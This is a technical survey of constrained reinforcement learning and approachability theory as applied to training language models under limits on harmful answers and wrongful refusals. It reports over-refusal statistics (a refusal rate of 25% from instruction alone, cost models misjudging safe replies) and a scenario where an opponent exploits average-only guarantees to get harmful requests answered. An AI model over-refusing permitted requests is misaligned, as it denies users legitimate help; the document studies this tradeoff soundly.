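Most proofs use *Slater's condition* to keep the multipliers bounded. It requires that some policy stay strictly below every limit. The slack, ζ, is the largest margin by which one policy can stay below all the limits at once. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) treats ζ as a measure of the size of the feasible region.

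Adding a limit can reduce the slack sharply. With only the harm limit of 0.25, refusing everything leaves a slack of 0.25. If refusals also have a limit of 0.25, the policy with the most slack is p = 0.4, where both losses are 0.24 and the slack is 0.01. At q = 0.5, only one policy meets both limits and its slack is zero, so Slater's condition fails.

Sun and Pappas derive a simple bound on the multipliers. Suppose the aim is to minimise a main loss whose best achievable value is C*, and that a safe policy has main loss C and stays at least σ below every limit. With the right multipliers, no policy can have a penalised loss below C*. The safe policy's penalised loss is at most C − σ times the sum of the multipliers. It follows that

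sum of the multipliers ≤ (C − C*)/σ.

In the screening example with only the harm limit, refusing everything has a main loss of 0.6 and a slack of 0.25. The bound is (0.6 − 0.225)/0.25 = 1.5, which equals the true multiplier. A harm limit of 0.01 leaves a slack of only 0.01, which explains why the multiplier can come close to 99.

Some newer methods do not need Slater's condition. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns over T episodes, with costs drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. The algorithm estimates the costs and optimises directly over occupancy measures that could plausibly meet the limits, given the uncertainty in the estimates. The algorithm's regret and cumulative violation both grow roughly as √T. Regret is the gap between its total reward and that of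 the best fixed policy within the limits, and cumulative violation is the total amount by which it exceeds a limit.

They prove the same rate for a stricter count in which safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. Under this count, the violation in the simple primal-dual run above grows by an average of about 0.094 per round for as long as the run continues, because five of every eight policies exceed the harm limit by 0.15.

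### Why the last policy can fail

Developers normally deploy the final policy from training. In the screening run, every individual policy is one of the two extremes, so the final one exceeds one of the two limits of 0.25.

Finding the right multiplier, λ = 1.5, would not solve the problem, because every p ties at that value. Szepesvári's post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice the same expected result, but only equal probabilities protect her if Bob changes his play. Similarly, every p is equally good in step 2 when λ = 1.5, but the multiplier stays there only if p = 0.375.

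The problem also appears with gradual policy updates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which a standard primal-dual method oscillated and its last policy broke the limit, while two modified methods approached a nearly optimal policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that primal-dual methods generally need averaging to converge.

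Averaging requires the developer to store every policy from training, and the limits hold only in expectation over the random choice among them, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In the screening example, a developer who draws one policy and keeps it has about a 62.5% chance of deploying a system that answers everything. In a small known model, the developer can avoid this by computing the mixture's occupancy measure and using the division rule to get one stationary policy. This is impractical when there are too many states to list.

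Another solution is to reward randomness slightly during training. The developer adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the objective. The best policy for a given multiplier is then unique and changes smoothly. In the screening example it is

p = 1/(1 + exp((0.6 − 0.4λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, p equals 0.375 when λ is about 1.37. With the same step size as before, once λ is close to this value, the remaining distance shrinks by roughly 30% per round, so the last policy itself meets the limit. In larger problems the entropy bonus also shifts the solution a little, so an accurate answer requires a small τ, which slows convergence.

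*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges under this kind of method for any number of limits. Lu and colleagues say the method needs about 1/ε¹⁰ policy-gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε. They reduce this to 1/ε³·⁵ for a related method in the discounted setting, given a good starting policy, so halving the error would multiply the work by about 11 instead of about 1,000. In their test problem with two actions, the usual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimum with no violation.

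### How much data the limits require

If the developer does not know the transition probabilities, the system has to estimate them. Theorists distinguish two goals for this case, both of which allow the policy to fall short of the best reward by up to ε. *Relaxed feasibility* also allows it to exceed each limit by up to ε, while *strict feasibility* does not allow it to exceed any limit.

Buckley and colleagues bound the number of samples needed to meet d limits. They assume finite sets of S states and A actions, known rewards and costs, and a simulator the algorithm can query for any state and action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, allowing small violations requires on the order of dSA/((1 − β)³ε²) samples, and allowing none requires d³SA/((1 − β)⁵ε²ζ²). Going from one limit to three multiplies the first bound by 3 and the second by 27. Only the second depends on the slack ζ, and all else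 being equal, reducing the slack from 0.25 to 0.01, as the refusal limit does in the screening example, multiplies that bound by 625.

Guaranteeing zero violation takes more samples because the algorithm needs a safety margin below each limit to allow for estimation error. The multiplier bound implies that a margin of Δ can reduce reward by an amount proportional to Δ/ζ, so to keep the reward loss within ε, Δ can be no larger than roughly εζ. The estimates then need an accuracy of about εζ. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, this takes on the order of 1/(εζ)² samples.

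The factor d³ may be larger than necessary. Buckley and colleagues attribute the extra d² to their proof, which has to cover a grid of multiplier values whose size grows exponentially with d. They cite an earlier bound for zero violation that is only linear in d, although it depends more strongly on the discount factor. The dependence on slack looks harder to remove. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) proves that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable for zero violation in a setting with one limit on a long-run average.

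Liu, Li and Yang (2026) do without the simulator in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their system learns from episodes of H steps, again with one limit. If small violations are acceptable, it needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for learning with no limit. Allowing no violations takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

"Zero violation" here holds with high probability over the data for the policy that the algorithm returns, but not necessarily for every run of that policy. The output that Wei and colleagues analyse draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, so it has the same weakness as the one-coin policy.

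A similar margin works when the unknown is the share q of harmful requests. Suppose q is 0.40 but the developer estimates it as 0.39. The policy that looks optimal then has p of about 0.36 and a true harm rate of 0.256, slightly above the limit. With 10,000 labelled requests, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.005. If the developer plans for q = 0.41 instead, the true harm rate is 0.244, and the wrongful refusal rate is about 0.009 higher than under the optimal policy for q = 0.40.

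### When the environment does not stay fixed

These guarantees assume that the environment is fixed and that the developer either knows it or can learn it. More data improves the estimate of q only if q stays the same. The policy with p = 0.375 was optimal for q = 0.4, but if the share of harmful requests rises to 0.6, its harm rate becomes 0.375. An opponent who sends only harmful requests can raise the harm rate to 0.625.

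Planning for a range of environments is a partial remedy. Varagapriya requires the limits to hold for the worst transition probabilities in a specified set. In the screening example, a developer who expects q to lie between 0.3 and 0.5 would choose p = 0.5. This keeps harm at or below 0.25 across the range, but at q = 0.4 it raises the wrongful refusal rate from 0.225 to 0.30. Varagapriya considers only stationary policies to keep the problem manageable, and notes that this can reduce performance. In an example from earlier work, a policy that also uses the date does better than every stationary one.

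## Training language models under harm limits

A language model has too many possible prompts and replies for the linear programme, and nobody can write down the true harm of each reply. To train one under a harm limit, developers therefore use the primal-dual method with two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up, and most later work changes one part of it.

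### How Safe RLHF works

The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fine-tune a chat model using people's judgements of its replies. It has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers compare replies to the same prompt and say which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also label each reply as safe or unsafe.
2. The developer trains a reward model R on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model C on the harm judgements. Each gives a reply a single number.
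3. The developer sets a limit on the expected cost.
4. Reinforcement learning fine-tunes the chat model on the combined score (R − λC)/(1 + λ), while the multiplier λ rises or falls with the average cost.

The reward model calculates the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). If A scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. The cost model works the same way for harm, but comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where safe replies end and unsafe ones begin. Dai and colleagues solve this with an extra training term that uses the safety labels to push the costs of unsafe replies above 0 and those of safe replies below 0.

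Ideally, every reply would cost at most 0. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost to −d. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ(average cost + d),

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate. The logarithm keeps λ positive.

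Training also penalises the chat model for moving away from its starting version, π₀. With a penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy for a given multiplier is

π(reply | prompt) ∝ π₀(reply | prompt) · exp((R − λC)/τ).

This policy changes smoothly with λ, so the penalty has the same stabilising effect as the entropy bonus in the screening example.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with seven billion parameters, for three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings rose. The multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harm better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, as judged by GPT-4. However, the multiplier alone did not cause the fall in harm, because each round also used new human judgements and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had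 written to attack the model.

The method enforces one limit on one combined harm score. Wrongful refusals have no limit of their own, so only the helpfulness score discourages them. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that also take images as input.

### A statistical test after training

Safe RLHF does not check whether the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check and call the method HC-RLHF. They keep some prompts aside, generate the trained model's replies to them, and require that

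average cost + t · s/√n ≤ limit,

where n is the number of replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the error probability δ that the developer accepts. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. The probability of returning a model over the limit is then at most δ, provided that the average cost is approximately normally distributed.

In the screening example with q = 0.4, a harm limit of 0.25, 4,000 test requests and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.009, so the measured harm rate must be 0.241 or lower. A policy with a true rate of 0.241 would pass the test only about half the time, so training has to target a lower rate. To achieve this, HC-RLHF also adds a margin to the estimated cost during training.

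The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and a single combined cost. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the true failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, but they weren't, because they resampled the same data. In another test, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. When GPT-4 judged their replies to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness. The rest were ties.

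Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the term that uses safety labels. Its zero point therefore depends on details of training, so it is unclear how much actual harm a limit of 0 allows. The statistical test controls the error in estimating the average score, but it cannot correct errors in the score itself.

### Cheaper and more stable training

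Safe RLHF requires training three models: the reward model, the cost model and the chat model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the chat model directly on comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend this idea to a cost limit. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives

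λC = R − τ ln(π/π₀) − a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt. A chat model trained by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons gives the differences in R. The developer can then train the final chat model on the harm comparisons, and so trains two models instead of three.

Du and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with one cost score. In one version, they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a weight rather than a limit. In another, they adjusted λ during training, but this required Dai and colleagues' cost model to measure the average cost. Both versions beat the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Dai and colleagues' own test set, both scored below the final Safe RLHF model. Those scores came from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, so they may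 not match human judgments.

The theoretical guarantee in Du and colleagues covers a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not the last one, which is the usual weakness of primal-dual training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses this by extrapolating each update. If the excess over the limit falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the usual rule raises the multiplier in proportion to 0.10. The new rule uses 2 × 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.05, because the excess is already shrinking.

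With the proposed method, the last policy provably converges to the optimum for any number of limits if training can choose any probabilities for the replies. For a neural network, convergence has been proved only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. In a toy problem with two possible replies and a 30% limit on one of them, the usual method kept oscillating while the proposed method settled.

The language-model experiment used Alpaca-7B with a single cost limit. The extrapolated method met the limit, while the usual method ended with worse safety scores. However, Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the usual method unstable. Their multiplier step was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, so the experiment does not show how much the extrapolated method helps at ordinary step sizes.

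### Fixed penalties and adjustment without retraining

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed coefficient κ, which penalizes any amount by which the average harm score exceeds its limit. They prove that this excess is at most ε if κ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. In their experiments they chose a moderate κ by trial and error, so the trained models do not automatically have this guarantee. The limit applies to the average of one harm score, not to each reply.

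Human reviewers compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to get around the safety training. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the new method 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The researchers had also replaced the cost model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

An operator can also leave the chat model unchanged and apply the limit when it generates replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sample several complete replies to each prompt and return the one with the highest R − λC. To find λ, they generate replies to a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost at different values of λ. Under the ideal policy, this cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. If the operator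 changes the limit, only the search has to be run again.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with one cost limit. The models exceeded the limit when the multiplier was smaller than the calibrated one, and lost helpfulness unnecessarily when it was larger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also met the limit at its calibrated multiplier. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods they compared. The theory applies to methods that choose between complete replies, and they describe the calibrated multiplier as a heuristic for methods that steer the model word by word.

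### A limit on the score is not a limit on harm

All these methods control a learned score, which may not track harm well. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified about 86% of replies correctly as safe or unsafe on data like its training data. Pandit and colleagues found much worse results on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but containing alarming words. On two sets of replies, Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 out of 1, while human reviewers scored 0.89 and 0.92. On another 1,000 prompts, the cost model marked only 94 of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, while reviewers judged at least 714 safe.

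Part of the problem may come from training on comparisons. Five replies to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless reply may then get a positive cost just because the other replies were even safer. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 labelled replies instead, and it scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the same XSTest replies. Under their labelling rule, any information that could help someone cause harm was unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so the classifier may still be too strict for some uses.

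*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how such errors can make a limit ineffective. The experiment sets two limits, each with its own multiplier. The model may help with at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, and used another language model to score its replies.

The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. A multiplier settles at a positive value only when the *scored* rate equals the limit, so the true rate at that point is

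true rate = limit − scorer's error.

For refusals, this gives 10% − 16% = −6%, which is impossible, so the refusal multiplier kept rising even though the true refusal rate was only about 2%. The pressure against refusing also made the harm limit less effective.

Han corrected the scorer by labelling 200 training replies for each question and fitting a curve from scores to observed rates. Over three training runs, the model helped with an average of 8.9% of harmful test prompts when trained without a limit, 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 4.8% with the corrected one. The model trained with the corrected scorer refused 4% of 100 harmless test prompts. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests lowered the rate of harmful help to 5.0% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 25%. These figures depend on the automated judge that labelled the test replies. In one corrected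 run with a somewhat different training rule, this judge labelled 7.1% of replies harmful, while another judge that also saw the images labelled 12.6% harmful, which is above the limit.

A standard training step can also cancel the multiplier's effect. The algorithm Han used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several replies to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of those scores. If the multiplier doubles every difference, it also doubles the spread, so the result does not change. With the division in place, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than without a limit. To make the limits work, Han had to remove the division or apply it before weighting the scores.

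### How one average can hide a harmful category

Even a perfect harm score can hide a problem if it combines several kinds of harm. Dai and colleagues label a reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm, privacy violations and child abuse. This is a strict test for each reply, but the limit applies to the average over all replies. Suppose the combined limit is 5% and the rates are as follows:

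| Category | Share of prompts | Harmful replies within the category | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| All others | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.9% |

The model meets the combined limit, but its harm rate on self-harm prompts is eight times what a 5% limit for that category would allow. A category that makes up a share s of the prompts can reach a rate of ℓ/s before it alone breaks a combined limit of ℓ. Here the share and the limit are both 5%, so the rate on self-harm prompts could reach 100%. Dai and colleagues' final rate of 2.45% could also include a much higher rate in one category. If all 14 categories were equally common and all the harmful replies fell into one, that category's rate would be about 34%.

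An average cost can be even less informative than an average rate, because very safe replies offset harmful ones. If 90% of replies are safe, with a cost of −5, and 10% are harmful, with a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which meets the limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

Han's results show a similar gap between types of attack. The corrected model's harm rate was 4.8% overall but 10.1% on image-based attacks from the JailbreakV benchmark. That group contains only about 140 prompts, too few to tell whether its true rate is above the 10% limit, but the rate is clearly much higher than the overall rate.

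None of these training experiments sets a separate limit for each harm category. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in eight categories, and HC-RLHF does at least as well in all of them. However, they measure how often a judge preferred each model's replies, which does not show whether either model meets a limit in each category. *MultiRisk* (2025), which filters finished outputs instead of training the model, sets separate limits on two harm scores and one measure of uncertainty. One of the harm scores averages the estimated probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm content, so a reply with a probability of 0.9 for self-harm and 0 for the other two would score only 0.3.

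A separate limit for each category would require more data. Han's training steps use eight prompts each, so a category with 5% of the prompts would be missing from about two thirds of steps, and its multiplier would often have no new information. A statistical test would also need wider margins. If the 4,000 test requests in the earlier example were split evenly among 14 categories, each category would have about 286. To keep the total error probability at 0.1, the developer could allow each test an error probability of 0.1/14. The margin for a limit of 0.25 would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.009. Developers could reduce the margin by collecting more prompts in the rare categories.

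### From training prompts to real users

An average over training prompts also differs from an average over users. In the table above, if self-harm prompts rose from 5% to 20% of the total, the combined harm rate would go from 3.9% to 9.6% without any change in the model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and deployment. They also state that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

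Training prompts are often unusual by design. Han used 120 harmful prompts, chosen because the original model gave harmful replies to them on some attempts but not others. These prompts are useful for training because the algorithm learns from differences between replies, but they do not represent any group of users. On HADES, a benchmark of image-based attacks that Han did not use in training, the corrected limits reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above the 10% limit.

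Most of the evidence also comes from small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its constrained method on a language model of only 70 million parameters, and the other experiments here use models of at most about eight billion. Han's one test on a larger model, with eight billion parameters, gave a different result from the main experiment. The model already met the harm limit, so the corrected multiplier stayed inactive, while the uncorrected scorer raised the harm rate from 3.7% to 4.7%. A model that starts with a harm rate of 0.47%, as Claude Fable 5.1 had on claude.ai, would give only about five harmful replies to 1,000 similar prompts, so the multiplier would depend on a rate estimated from those few replies.

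## Correcting course from the running averages

A policy trained on one mix of requests can exceed its limits when the mix changes. An adaptive policy can keep count of its errors and refuse more or less often as the counts change. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) shows exactly which limits such corrections can guarantee against every opponent.

The system does not need memory when there is only one kind of loss, because John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some fixed mixture of actions does as well against the worst opponent as the system could do if it knew the opponent's probabilities in advance. This no longer holds with two kinds of loss. In the screening example, a system that knows the mix of requests can meet a shared limit of 0.25, but a stationary policy that does not know the mix cannot guarantee one below 0.5.

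*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an even simpler case. A player and an opponent each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the player wants the two numbers to be equal. No fixed number guarantees this. But if they play repeatedly and the player always copies the opponent's previous number, their averages differ by at most 1/T after T rounds.

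### Two forms of the theorem

Blackwell's theorem concerns a closed convex set of acceptable loss vectors, called the *target*. For a list of limits, the target contains every vector with each entry at or below its limit. The target is an *approachable set* if the system can drive its running average loss vector to the target against any opponent. *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals* defines this to mean that, for every tolerance ε, the system has a strategy and a round N after which the expected distance from the average to the target stays within ε. The same N must work for every opponent.

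Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states the theorem with two equivalent conditions. A closed convex target is approachable exactly when either one holds. The *reply condition* requires that, for every mixture of actions the opponent might use, the system has a mixture whose expected loss vector lies in the target. A half-space is the region on one side of a straight line (or of a plane, if there are three losses). The *half-space condition* requires that, for every half-space containing the target, the system has a mixture that keeps the expected loss vector in that half-space whatever the opponent does.

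Abernethy and colleagues use the minimax theorem to show that the reply condition and the half-space condition are equivalent. The reply condition looks too generous because it lets the system see the opponent's mixture before choosing its own. In the half-space condition the system must commit first, but it only has to control one weighted sum of the losses. Suppose the reply condition holds, and take a half-space u·x ≤ b that contains the target. The system can then keep u·x at or below b against any known mixture. Since u·x is a single number, the minimax theorem implies that some fixed mixture keeps it at or below b against every opponent.

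For the converse, suppose the opponent has a mixture with no acceptable reply. The loss vectors the system can obtain against this mixture form a convex set that does not touch the target, so a line separates the two sets. The half-space on the target's side of that line then fails the half-space condition.

### Which limits the screening system can keep

The reply condition gives a simple formula for the screening example. Let the limits be c₁ on harmful answers and c₂ on wrongful refusals. Against a share q of harmful requests, the system needs a refusal probability p with q(1 − p) ≤ c₁ and p(1 − q) ≤ c₂. This means that p must be at least 1 − c₁/q and at most c₂/(1 − q). Such a p exists exactly when

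c₁/q + c₂/(1 − q) ≥ 1.

The opponent will pick the q that makes the left side smallest. This is q = √c₁/(√c₁ + √c₂), where the left side equals (√c₁ + √c₂)². The system can therefore keep both limits against every sequence of requests exactly when

√c₁ + √c₂ ≥ 1.

Limits of 0.25 each just satisfy this. A fixed refusal probability can guarantee the two limits only if c₁ + c₂ is at least 1.

| Limit on harmful answers | Lowest refusal limit with memory | Lowest refusal limit with a fixed p |
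|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Memory helps most when the two limits are similar. Even with memory, an operator who sets a harm limit of 0.01 has to accept wrongful refusals on 81% of all requests in the worst case.

If the limits are too strict for the formula, the target is *excludable*: whatever the system does, the opponent can keep the long-run average at least a fixed distance away from it. Every closed convex target is either approachable or excludable. If some mixture of requests has no acceptable reply, the opponent can exclude the target by repeating that mixture forever. Suppose both limits are 0.2 and the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between a harmful and a harmless request. The two expected losses add up to 0.5 in every round, so at least one long-run average is 0.25 or higher. An ordinary population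 of users with an even mix of requests has the same effect, so the opponent does not need to be hostile or react to the system.

Setting a separate limit on each rate always gives a convex target. Some nonconvex targets are neither approachable nor excludable, although *Weak Approachability* proves that every set is one or the other under weaker definitions of both terms.

### How the algorithm works

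Blackwell's proof supplies a strategy as well as a condition. Before each decision, the system does the following:

1. It computes the average loss vector so far and finds the closest point in the target.
2. If the average is already in the target, it takes any action.
3. Otherwise, it draws a line through the closest point, at right angles to the direction of the excess, and chooses a mixture that keeps the next expected loss vector on the target's side of this line.

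With separate limits, the closest point is easy to find by lowering every entry that is over its limit to the limit. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the two averages in the screening example exceed their limits, with 0 for an average that does not. The next expected loss (x₁, x₂) has to satisfy the half-space inequality

e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ ≤ e₁c₁ + e₂c₂.

The system can do this by refusing with probability p = e₁/(e₁ + e₂). The left side is then e₁e₂/(e₁ + e₂) for either kind of request, so the opponent gains nothing by switching between them. The inequality holds for all excesses if √c₁ + √c₂ is at least 1.

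Suppose both limits are 0.25 and the average after 20 requests is (0.40, 0.20). Only harm exceeds its limit, by 0.15, so p = 1 and the system refuses. The half-space inequality requires the next harm loss to be at most 0.25, and a refusal makes it 0. The average harm falls to 8/21, or about 0.38, and the average refusal rate stays below 0.25 even if the request was harmless.

Suppose the average after 20 requests is (0.30, 0.35). The excesses are 0.05 and 0.10, so the system refuses with probability 0.05/0.15 = 1/3. The right side of the inequality is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0375. A harmful request has an expected loss of (2/3, 0), so the left side is 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.033. A harmless request has an expected loss of (0, 1/3), so the left side is 0.10 × 1/3, also about 0.033. The inequality holds in both cases.

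Refusing with probability 1/3 brings the expected average closer to the target whether the request is harmful or harmless. Wrongful refusals are further over their limit, which is a reason to answer, but if the request is harmful, answering it moves the average to (0.333, 0.333) and increases the distance to the target from 0.112 to 0.118.

This rule needs only two error counts and the number of requests so far. These numbers grow without limit, so the rule does not show that a bounded memory is enough. It also assumes that the system learns after each decision whether the request was harmful.

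A more practical weakness is that a long series of harmless requests lets the system answer many harmful ones later. Suppose the system answers whenever its average is inside the target. After 9,000 harmless requests, both averages are zero. An opponent can then send 3,000 harmful requests, and the system will answer them all, raising the harm average to 0.25. The theorem allows this because it limits only the average over the whole run. Because the system can choose freely while its average is inside the target, it can also pursue a second aim, such as being as useful as possible.

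### How quickly the average reaches the target

The proof of the convergence rate takes only a few lines, and *Approachability in Two-Player Games* gives a version of it. Let aₜ be the average after t rounds, sₜ the closest point in the target, dₜ the distance between them and x the next loss vector. The new average satisfies

(t + 1)(aₜ₊₁ − sₜ) = t(aₜ − sₜ) + (x − sₜ).

The new distance to the target is at most the distance to sₜ, so taking squared lengths on both sides gives

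(t + 1)²dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²dₜ² + 2t(aₜ − sₜ)·(x − sₜ) + |x − sₜ|².

By the half-space inequality, the expected value of the middle term is at most zero. If every loss vector is within M of the closest point, the expected value of t²dₜ² therefore grows by at most M² per round. After T rounds it is at most M²T, so the typical distance (the root mean square of d) is at most M/√T.

In the screening example with limits of 0.25, M is about 1.03. After 10,000 requests, the bound on the distance is about 0.01, or roughly 100 more errors than a limit allows. That excess is small for a limit of 0.25, but it would double the error rate allowed by a limit of 0.01. For strict limits, this guarantee is therefore useful only after very long runs.

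Shimkin shows that the distance to the target can shrink faster, in proportion to (log T)/T, if the target has a smooth boundary. A target made of separate limits has a corner, so this result does not cover it. The result also averages over the system's random choices, which add a random error of order 1/√T to the actual losses.

### The connection with regret

Blackwell observed in 1956 that his theorem also shows how to keep regret low against the best fixed action when there is a single loss. A *no-regret* algorithm makes this regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. To apply the theorem, we use a vector with one entry for each action, showing how much more the system lost than that action would have. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entries. The reply condition holds because a system that knew the opponent's mixture could choose the best action against it, which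 would leave no entry positive. Blackwell's algorithm then chooses each action with probability proportional to its average regret so far, ignoring actions with negative regret.

Abernethy and colleagues proved the reverse: any no-regret algorithm for a suitable problem with a linear loss can also solve an approachability problem. Shimkin's version is easy to follow for a list of limits c. Let w be a vector of nonnegative prices, one for each limit, with length at most 1. The distance from an average a to the target is the largest value of w·(a − c) over all such price vectors. In each round:

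1. A no-regret algorithm sets the prices w, aiming to make the total of w·(x − c) as large as possible.
2. The system chooses a mixture for which w·(x − c) is at most zero, whatever the opponent does. In the screening example, it refuses with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂).

The total payoff of the constraint weights is therefore at most zero. The best fixed weights in hindsight would have had a total payoff of T times the final distance. The difference is at most the regret, so the final distance is at most the regret divided by T.

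If the no-regret algorithm is gradient descent, it adjusts the weights much as the primal-dual method adjusts its multipliers. But for given weights, the primal-dual method may answer every request or refuse every request. Here the system chooses a mix of answering and refusing that is safe against both kinds of request, so the guarantee holds even against an opponent.

The equivalence does not always preserve the best possible speed. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, give cases where the system can keep its average exactly inside the target, but the regret problem that Abernethy and colleagues' method produces has unavoidable regret. They preserve the speed by using a broader notion of regret, which compares the system's actions with transformed versions of them, including some it could not actually take.

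The choice of distance matters too. Dann and colleagues note that ordinary straight-line distance can lead to regret of order √(TK) with K actions, while the best possible order is √(T log K). With 100 actions, √T is multiplied by 10 in the first case and by about 2 in the second. An operator with many limits usually cares about the largest single excess, and using that as the distance can reduce regret in the same way.

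Lee and colleagues add another equivalence, with a goal called gradient equilibrium that is useful for adjusting thresholds in use.

### From single decisions to learned policies

The same idea works when each choice is a whole policy. Miryoosefi and colleagues used it to build ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimisation), their method of changing the weights and mixing the resulting policies. Each step of an episode produces a vector of measurements, such as the distance travelled and whether the system hit a rock. The expected discounted total of these vectors must lie in a convex target set.

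A no-regret algorithm sets the weights. The final mixture's distance from the target exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most the average regret of the weights plus any errors in the reinforcement learning. So even when no policy can meet all the requirements, the method gets close to the nearest achievable result.

A convex target can also express requirements that are not separate limits. In their grid-world experiments, Miryoosefi and colleagues required short routes and a low chance of hitting a rock, along with visits spread fairly evenly over the grid. Their method was competitive with an earlier one on the separate limits, but the earlier one could not handle the spread requirement.

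ApproPO makes its corrections during training, in a fixed environment, and the finished system does not respond to errors after deployment. Its guarantee covers expected measurements, while Blackwell's algorithm also controls the actual running average against an opponent.

### When the limits cannot all be met

Blackwell's theorem also shows how far an operator has to loosen limits that are too strict. Suppose the operator of the screening system wants at most 0.01 harmful answers and 0.25 wrongful refusals per request. The square roots of these limits add up to 0.6, which is below the required 1, so an opponent can keep the operator from meeting both. The operator could keep the harm limit and raise the refusal limit to 0.81, or keep the refusal limit and raise the harm limit to 0.25. Raising both by the same amount gives limits of about 0.144 and 0.384. The theorem doesn't determine which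 option is best, because that depends on how bad each error is.

*Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2016) gives the general formula for how far a target must be expanded, equally in all directions, for the system to approach it. Each opponent mixture has a reply that comes closest to the target. The required expansion is the largest of these closest distances over all opponent mixtures.

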